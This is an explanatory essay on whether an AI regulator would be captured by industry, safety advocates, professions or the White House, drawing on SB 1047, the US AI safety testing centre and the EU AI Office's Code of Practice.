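# Would an AI regulator be captured by industry or by AI safety advocates?

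## What capture means and who is expected to do it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve a particular group at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, oil and banks, and since 2023 it has become a standard objection to a government agency for artificial intelligence. Many of the proposed agencies would oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which few companies can afford to train. Some proposals would require a license from the regulator to train or release such a model.

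The objectors disagree about who would capture the agency. Many expect the largest AI companies to take it over and use it against smaller rivals. Others expect AI safety advocates, people and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, to staff it and run it according to their own view of the danger. Some worry more about established professions with jobs to protect, or about the White House.

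Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, prompted much of this debate in May 2023 when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that powerful AI systems should need a licence from a new agency, which could also withdraw the licence and enforce safety standards. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle quotes the proposal and notes that Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. Critics tend to suspect that market leaders who ask for rules on their own product want protection from competitors.

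### From Stigler to a test

That suspicion goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people, which no private firm may do. An industry that gets the state to use this power on its behalf can obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have control over entry than cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it.

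One of Stigler's examples concerns trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways.

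Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He also didn't limit the idea to business. He wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people", which could include a profession or the supporters of a cause.

Stigler thought one could infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners always finds some. They ask for three things before anyone alleges capture: an account of the public interest that others could dispute, a shift in policy away from it and towards a special interest, and deliberate action by that interest that plausibly caused much of the shift. An AI rule that suits big firms may just be a mistake, or a good rule with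 a side effect.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) brought the concept to AI policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through some particular channel. This excludes good rules that a company persuaded an agency to adopt, as well as mistakes an agency made without industry's help. The definition covers both rules that are too weak and rules that shut out competitors, whereas most people who use the term about AI mean only the second kind.

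Wei and colleagues list fifteen channels. Four of them come up again and again in arguments about AI:

- Lobbying, in which a group puts its case to officials directly.
- Jobs that pass between agency and industry, so that officials regulate former colleagues or possible future employers.
- Dependence on industry information. A developer knows how it trained a model and what the model did in testing, and the regulator may know only what the developer chooses to share.
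- A shared outlook, in which officials adopt the assumptions of people they mix with or admire, without anyone having to ask them for a favour.

The definitions of these channels all name industry as the actor, but a safety charity or trade union can also lobby, supply staff and expertise, and shape how officials see a problem.

These definitions raise four questions about any alleged case: who had influence, through which channel, which decision changed, and who lost. They are hard to answer in full, even for Stigler's example of truck payload limits. The railways had influence, the payload limit was the decision, and truckers and their customers lost. Stigler calls the railways' part in the rule "incontrovertible" but does not describe the channel they used.

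With AI, the hardest question about capture is whether the public lost. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should be for and collected 14 goals, but only preventing harm came up in most interviews. If a regulator delays a model by six months, whether people think the public gained or lost will depend on how plausible they find it that the model could help a terrorist build a weapon.

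### An agency for the incumbents

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and Neil Chilson argued against a new federal agency in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing*, three weeks after Altman testified. Their capture argument has three premises. The first is that all agencies drift towards the interests of those they regulate, and that agencies overseeing a single industry drift furthest, because agency and industry both dislike disruption. The second is that large incumbents will help design the first rules, and the third is that these firms gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. They conclude that the agency would favour today's leaders and slow innovation, perhaps so much that the public would be better off without it.

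They also argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so an agency for all its uses would regulate the whole economy and duplicate the expertise of existing agencies. Thierer (2024) similarly told a House subcommittee that Congress should build on existing powers sector by sector. He based his case on innovation and competition with China and did not discuss capture. Slower innovation is a drawback of regulation, but it is evidence of capture only if some group caused it for its own benefit.

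The two arguments are hard to reconcile. If single-industry regulators are the easiest to capture, then the existing agencies that Thierer and Chilson prefer, such as those for road vehicles and medicines, are the ones to worry about, and an economy-wide AI agency should be harder to capture. The capture argument is strongest against a body that deals only with a few frontier developers, to which the objection about sprawling jurisdiction applies least.

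Carpenter and Moss offer a more general reply by distinguishing strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The contributors to their book studied a range of mostly American agencies and found capture far from complete in each. The risk of capture is a reason not to create a regulator only if the capture would be strong, and Thierer and Chilson assert only that the public might end up worse off.

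Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a founder of the research team Google Brain, made a narrower argument about open-source models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer who has published the weights can do neither. Licence conditions that companies with closed models meet easily could therefore rule out free models, and firms that now build on free models would have to rent access to one from a licence holder.

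Meta was giving its models away at the time, and Wei and colleagues name LeCun among the people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. That is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's response, which was that he too opposed regulatory capture and wanted licences only for systems above a certain capability. Such a threshold would spare hobbyists and small start-ups, but not a frontier developer that releases its models openly, or the many firms that depend on its models.

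Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist at a think tank who dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps newcomers out. This objection weakens the general argument, but it is less effective against LeCun and Ng's version, because an open model spares the next firm that expense. It is still disputed whether publishing the most capable models endangers the public. If it does, a rule against publishing them may be sound policy regardless of who profits.

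There are also reasons to doubt licensing other than capture. Daniel Carpenter (2024) finds that an approval process like the US Food and Drug Administration's may suit frontier AI poorly, in part because the product is hard to define and the harms are uncertain.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Unlike these two arguments, Yandle's theory gives safety advocates a role. Decades ago he observed that laws against Sunday liquor sales were supported by both Baptists, who objected to drink on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who had no legal competition on Sundays. He argues that regulation is especially likely to last when one group supports it out of conviction and another for the money. Yandle writes that Altman's testimony may be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that a sheltered market could also give OpenAI the advantage of helping to set everyone else's standards.

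The technology investor Marc Andreessen made the theory famous in AI circles. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he cast people who fear that AI will destroy humanity as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. He argued that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right about the danger, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are skilled operators.

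His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to shrink the biggest banks, but those banks are now much larger. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), written for Andreessen's firm, adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the law passed. The economist Sam Peltzman, who is sympathetic to Stigler's theory, also links the exit of many small banks to the law's high compliance costs, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

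So small banks plausibly lost. But Peltzman treats the closures as a side effect that even a beneficial regulation can have, and heavy fixed costs would reduce the number of small banks whether or not a large bank had helped draft the law. Andreessen says that the big banks co-opted the law but does not show how. McCune's remedy is odd in this light, because he wants company builders on every regulatory body that deals with new technology. That would greatly expand one channel of capture, the movement of people between jobs in industry and at the agency.

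Andreessen goes further and suggests that some Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to spread alarm. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of its supporting links and found a Stanford project on both the benefits and the dangers of AI. Salaries do give people a financial interest, but that is equally true of Andreessen's own staff. He concedes that attacking motives is not enough and that the arguments must be answered on their merits.

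A 2026 article from the R Street Institute calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of setting out to capture anyone. In its account, advocates change how lawmakers understand an unfamiliar technology, and established firms then shape the resulting rules to their advantage, so that compliance costs fall on smaller competitors. The article also gives firms a motive for seeking protection that was harder to see in 2023, which is the pressure of competition. Leadership in AI has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. The companies' positions on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024, are a better guide than their incentives to whether they have in fact sought protection.

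In both versions the safety advocates lose, or at best unwittingly serve someone else's interests, so neither version supports the prediction that advocates would capture the agency for themselves. Stigler's theory does not readily support it either. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Peltzman admits that the theory has no role for public-interest campaigners such as Greenpeace. Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value safety more than the general public does, and could in principle capture a regulator to promote it. For AI, this would mean an agency whose staff block or delay models that most people, if properly informed, would want to have. This could be capture even if nobody made money from it. But it is hard to establish what properly informed people would want while experts still disagree about the size of the risk.

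### Critics who want stronger rules

Fear of industry capture is just as common among people who want more regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, ranks it high among the concerns about any new agency. The institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* covers lobbying, staff who move between agency and industry, consultants who work for agency and industry at once, and regulators that depend on industry fees. It also describes a problem specific to AI, which is that a regulator that wants to test large models will probably need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose products it oversees.

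Thierer concludes that the agency should not exist, while AI Now wants one that treats companies as adversaries and is designed from the start on the assumption that they will try to influence it. But Stigler's logic suggests that stronger powers make an agency more worth capturing, because it can do more to a company's rivals. AI Now also concedes that agencies that refuse to hire from industry can miss out on the best people, particularly in fast-moving technical fields. However, an agency too weak to hurt anyone gives many companies what they would have lobbied for anyway.

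AI ethics scholars also complain about which uses of AI get attention. One told Wei and colleagues that the focus on text and image generation means police, military and surveillance uses are ignored. On this view, a company can gain a great deal before any rule exists by deciding which harms officials talk about.

This comment comes from interviews that are the closest thing to systematic evidence on who people expect to capture a regulator. Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, and a few were from the EU and Britain. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Wei showed each interviewee a table of channels and asked which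 mattered most at the time.

| Channel | What industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and measures officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds or promotes researchers who may sway officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds or selects what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' regard for executives and engineers | 7 |
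| Media capture | Influences journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Thierer, Andreessen and LeCun all focus on the use of regulation against competitors, but only three of the experts discussed it, and two of those experts played it down. Most of the experts also thought that US policy at the time did not yet amount to capture.

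These numbers deserve some caution because they count opinions from a small, hand-picked group that left out the people who know best what companies want. More importantly, Wei's table included only channels for industry influence. The interviews could hardly have turned up capture by safety advocates or by a profession, so the absence of both from the results is very little evidence against either.

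### An office with too little to do

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, described this overlooked kind of captor in May 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He assumes that AI will threaten the livelihoods of politically powerful groups within ten or twenty years, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups and from the politicians who listen to them. His example of a regulator is the Frontier Model Division, the office that SB 1047 would have created to guard against catastrophic risks.

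Once the office opens, its staff find little to do. The FBI and other agencies will step in if AI-assisted attacks become common. Otherwise, the staff file safety certificates from developers, since the bill gives them no power to approve models. They want to show that they are useful.

Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, or move them to cheaper private schools that rely on it. Public schools lose pupils and then jobs. The teachers' unions, among the strongest political forces in California, raise the alarm with legislators. The legislators turn to the one office that understands frontier models and ask whether the AI tutors are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. The law gives the office no authority over these questions, but the tutors probably run on models whose certificates it has on file, and its budget depends on the legislators who are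 asking.

So the staff reread the certificates. Developers have had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models are safe, and because experts disagree about what good safety practice is, staff who want to find fault with a certificate can. The office sends a stern letter, which may be followed by a subpoena or a lawsuit. In the next session, grateful legislators give the office more staff and wider powers. Under the draft that Ball was reading, the office could already change at will the amount of computing that brings an adapted version of a large model under its authority, and perhaps set a different threshold for education.

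Each of the four questions has an answer here. The unions have the influence, and they use it through legislators who control the budget. The decision they influence is enforcement against tutoring models, and the families who wanted the tutors lose. The unions belong to neither the AI industry nor the safety movement, and safety advocates might be dismayed to see their office spend its time on tutoring models. Older accounts of capture allow for this. Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who counted professions among the small groups that can collect the benefits of a public programme.

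The story is hypothetical, and it works only if every step happens. Ball admits that a judge would have to decide the lawsuit and might not accept a catastrophe statute as a tool of school policy. It is also unclear how much the new office would add. Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (*Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*) that doctors' licensing and teachers' unions could in effect outlaw AI in health care and education. These professions already have those powers, so if he is right, they can block AI without a frontier-model regulator, though one would give them another way to do it.

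A reader who commented under Ball's article accepted the incentives he described but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that without an agency, politicians will respond to a scandal by writing new rules in a panic, and that those rules will probably be broader and worse, with the same interest groups trying to influence them. The reader would have preferred a federal law that forbids this kind of misuse or, failing that, a minimal regulator now.

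## Two American attempts: California's Frontier Model Division and the federal testing centre

The Frontier Model Division in Ball's story about teachers' unions never opened. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco proposed it in early 2024 as part of SB 1047, then replaced it with a board that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The drafts still show what a group would have gained by capturing the Division, and the fight over them shows who was already trying to influence it.

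### The powers on offer

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version of the bill, which placed the Division in the state's Department of Technology. The Division would have written binding safety standards for the largest models and reviewed safety certificates that developers signed under penalty of perjury. It would also have advised legislators on AI bills when they asked, which could have given it a say in its own future powers.

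By June the Division's duties no longer included writing standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but it had gained other powers. From 2027 it would reset each year the amount of computing that brought a model under the law. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model. The committee insisted that this was not a licensing regime, but requiring a certificate before release comes fairly close to one.

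Only the Attorney General, not the Division, could take a developer to court. The Division also could not change the rule that the law covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million, although that rule did not exempt a company that heavily adapted someone else's large model.

Developers would have paid for the Division through fees on the certificates they filed. AI Now counts dependence on industry fees as a route to capture, but these fees were compulsory, so no developer could have threatened to withhold them. The fees would instead have given the Division an incentive to cover more models, and it could have done so by lowering the computing threshold, which it would also have set. The draft tied the fees to reasonable costs, which limits that incentive without removing it.

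Either safety advocates or large developers could have used these powers to their advantage. Advocates could have accredited only auditors who shared their view of the danger. Developers could have pressed for auditors who depended on them for business, or for thresholds that also covered smaller rivals.

### The people who wrote the bill

The prediction that safety advocates would run the Division rests largely on who drafted the bill. In California, outside groups known as sponsors often help write bills and campaign for them. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs. The non-profit had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning.

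Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the technology outlet Pirate Wires, argued that the group had effectively drafted the bill. Ball added that people who draft a law are "often well-positioned for a bureaucratic or other gatekeeping role" in enforcing it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the lobbying arm, had described its part as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

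Ball names nobody who wanted such a post. He infers the danger from the opportunity, which is reasonable up to a point, since few people outside the safety movement and the AI companies knew enough to do the job. But under the June draft, the governor and legislative leaders would have chosen the five-member board that supervised the Division. The draft reserved seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and none for a safety expert.

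The better-documented complaint was about money. Brandon Gorrell, also writing for Pirate Wires, reported in July 2024 that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety tools, while his non-profit's lobbying arm promoted a bill that required outside audits. Hendrycks answered that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits, and that the auditors would work like accountants, checking that a developer had done what it promised. Gorrell countered that those auditors would still need data from tools like Gray Swan's.

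About a week later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, values the stake at about $20 million. That is a lot to give up, though he did it only after the story came out. His divestment also doesn't affect Ball's argument about jobs, because an official can favour a cause without owning shares.

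Brian Chau, executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, attacked the donors instead. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, he wrote that the bill served only the billionaires who fund "AI Doom", and that they really do believe in human extinction. If so, their money would buy a policy they think will save lives, and donors to most campaigns hope for something similar. Whether this would harm the public depends on whether they are wrong about the danger.

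### Big companies on both sides

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), campaigned hard against the bill but made a different complaint. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued on the firm's behalf that big companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape definitions such as what counts towards the cost of training a model. He called this "blatant regulatory capture". In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that the Division had "unchecked discretion" over its thresholds and might extend them to start-ups.

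Another partner at the firm, Martin Casado, came closer to blaming safety advocates. On the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, he told his colleague Sriram Krishnan that the bill was a classic case of Baptists and bootleggers. His Baptists were safety groups with billionaire backers, but when he turned to the bootleggers, he talked about Wiener rather than any company. These three a16z statements include no prediction that safety advocates would staff the Division.

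In Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, Wiener answered the charge about big companies by pointing out that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it let them capture the regulator. A year after Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, OpenAI also opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill.

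This is fairly good evidence that the three opponents did not expect the Division to shelter them from competition. It is weaker evidence about what they would have done later, because a company that fails to stop a law still has strong reason to lobby the office that applies it.

Casado had a stronger case about Anthropic, which supported the bill after Wiener accepted some of the company's amendments. He argued that a duty to follow best practice would let the company that spends most on safety set the standard for everyone else. The final text of *SB 1047* gives his argument some support, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether the developer's safety plan was worse than those of developers with comparable models.

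Anthropic had also proposed dropping the Division, and Wiener said he was "not wedded" to it. So an AI company influenced the bill by lobbying and got the change it had asked for. But it is hard to say who lost, because the Division's critics had disliked it all along and its main duties went to other offices.

### A board, a veto and a narrower law

The August amendments created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and split the Division's work between the Attorney General and the state's existing Government Operations Agency.

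| Task | June 2024 draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Receive developers' yearly compliance statements | Division | Attorney General |
| Update computing thresholds | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Oversee auditing | Division accredits auditors | Government Operations Agency writes audit rules, with the board's approval |
| Issue guidance on preventing catastrophic harm | Not among the Division's duties | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
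| Sue developers | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The sponsors advertised this as the end of the Division, while Chau called it a change of name. He was partly right, since the board would have had a veto over guidance on what developers had to do, a power the June draft did not give the Division. But the board could only have approved or rejected guidance written by another agency.

The governor would have nominated five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have picked the other four, two of them academics. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so even the industry seat could not have gone to someone with shares in a frontier developer.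 This rule would not have excluded a safety advocate without such shares, but the bill reserved only one seat for a safety expert, and whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time.

The legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law about only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

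Wei and colleagues' definition of capture includes rules that industry has weakened, so the veto should also be tested against it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the veto may reflect the influence of Ron Conway, a technology investor and major donor to Newsom who apparently lobbied against the bill. It also cites a poll, worded by agreement between supporters and opponents, in which Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25. This evidence makes industry influence plausible, but it does not show that Conway changed Newsom's mind, and the poll measures what Californians wanted, which may differ from what would have served them.

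In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which created no new regulator. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered, but only the legislature can make them.

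To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed mandatory audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Safety groups and Anthropic still supported the bill. The safety groups accepted a law with no agency for them to run, which counts against the idea that they wanted jobs as regulators.

### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

The final version of SB 1047 would have required California's guidance to be at least consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anyone who captured the institute would therefore also have gained some influence in California. The institute published advice and tested models that developers agreed to share, but it could not license, fine or block anyone.

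In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on two anonymous sources, which is weak evidence of how staff across a large agency felt.

Christiano was also well qualified. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. He had led a safety team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. The Commerce Department named him head of AI safety in April, under a director who had come from the White House economic staff, and no public walkout followed.

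Christiano's appointment shows that someone from the safety movement could reach a senior post, but capture also requires a bad decision. Ball may have identified one in his Pirate Wires article, where he complained that the institute's new guidelines on preventing misuse made recommendations that open-source developers could not possibly follow. This would be capture if Christiano or his allies had pushed for those recommendations and the public had lost good open models as a result. But Ball gives no evidence about who shaped the guidelines, and developers were free to ignore them.

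### Fellows and campaign money

Politico made a broader version of the charge in October 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network was focusing officials on speculative catastrophes and steering them towards licensing that could favour leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

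That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. Safety donors and technology companies were therefore using the same channel. A fellow can influence how an office sees a problem, especially when nobody else there understands the technology, but having a fellow there falls short of changing a decision.

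Campaign money has since grown much larger than these salaries. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures do not measure the relative strength of the two camps, because the first is a fund's total and the second is a single gift. But Anthropic is one of the largest AI companies, and its funding of the campaign for stricter rules makes it harder to treat industry and safety advocates as separate groups that might capture a regulator.

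### White House control of the centre

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and moved its emphasis from safety to innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the federal testing centre. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department thanked him and said it had decided on a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post account that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

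Barring a company's recent employees from the body that tests its models is a standard protection against industry capture. But the objection was reportedly to Anthropic in particular, even though Burns had also worked for its main rival. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had been so poor that the president's chief of staff had to help reopen communication, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The administration may have been avoiding a conflict of interest, or punishing a company it disliked.

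His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

In June, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. The officials were preparing a classified testing process under a new executive order. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had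 completed its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. The Associated Press then reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

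There is a case for closer control. The centre belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president, and voters can hold a president responsible for AI policy, but not a laboratory director. Publishing exactly how well a model can break into computer networks might also help attackers. But testers who answer informally to political staff may find it difficult to report results that contradict the White House's opinion of a company. Secrecy also hurts the industry. The Republican senator Ted Budd, in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), praised the centre's research as useful to American developers and called for more of it.

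The White House clearly influenced the centre through appointments and reporting lines. It changed who led the centre and, according to The Standing, what the centre published. Outside researchers and smaller companies lost access to the results. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires a shift towards some special interest, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

The most obvious candidates are technology investors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Krishnan, who had hosted Casado's attack on SB 1047 while working at a16z, both became White House advisers on AI. Axios reported in June that Sacks had moved to an advisory council, that Krishnan was about to leave, and that a colleague, Ryan Baasch, was carrying on their work. Opponents of SB 1047 had therefore gained power in Washington, as Christiano had under the previous administration. But nothing in these accounts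 connects Sacks or Krishnan to Burns's removal or the end of publication, or shows that any company received gentler treatment. The natural place to look for such favouritism is the centre's own reports, which it no longer publishes.

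## Industry influence: the EU AI Office and three older US regulators

The European Union already has a dedicated AI regulator, the AI Office, which can fine the companies it oversees. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies lobbied for most of a year over what those rules would require in practice. The office has had its full powers only since August 2026, so people in the AI debate look to US regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power for evidence of how industry influence works over decades.

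### The AI Office and its Code

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Office can use in turn. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the developer's model directly or through independent experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum could exceed €9 billion.

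The Office does not issue licences, so a company that captured it could not use it to keep newcomers waiting for permission. The company could press for the recall of a rival's model, but the more obvious benefit would be lenient enforcement.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act late and left their developers' duties vague, and that the usual process for writing technical standards was too slow to fill the gaps. Lawmakers instead chose a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its strictest chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

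Thirteen experts led the drafting of the Code from September 2024. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that humans could lose control of it, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, was lead author of a 2023 paper that the AI Now Institute cites for the idea of singling out models by the computing power used to train them. So people close to the AI safety movement had a large part in writing the Code.

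About 1,000 people took part in the wider process, and the drafters received 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers had much better access than anyone else. They had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that those organisations never received the minutes.

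In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them to expect only minor changes.

A Commission spokesman replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the third draft, which lists workshops for developers as part of the process. The Commission could have defended the workshops by saying that developers know their models best, but that would not explain why others did not get the minutes.

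Access became more unequal towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few leading US companies had private meetings with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had given one of them, Wavestone, a partner award in late 2024, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of another, the research institute CEPS. The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The consultants reportedly prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Summarising gives some influence over what the drafters read, but the campaigners did not identify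 a passage that the consultants had changed.

### How the Code changed

The drafts of the Code are better evidence of influence than the guest lists. The table compares the final Code of July 2025 with earlier drafts, using the texts and a comparison in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

| Duty | Earlier draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list (first draft) | Off the mandatory list, but developers must consider discrimination when looking for further risks |
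| Protect models from theft | Meet at least a fixed security standard (third draft) | Set and justify a security goal of one's own |
| Publish safety summaries | For every model with systemic risk (third draft) | Not for models as safe as one already assessed |
| Check bought-in data for copyright problems | Reasonable "due diligence" (first draft) | No separate measure |
| Prevent output that infringes copyright | "Reasonable efforts" (third draft) | Firm commitment to technical safeguards |
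| Use outside evaluators before release | Yes, with exceptions (third draft) | Yes, with exceptions |
| Keep records of serious incidents | Three years (third draft) | Five years |

Companies probably influenced the change on discrimination. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, treated discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for assessing this risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional.

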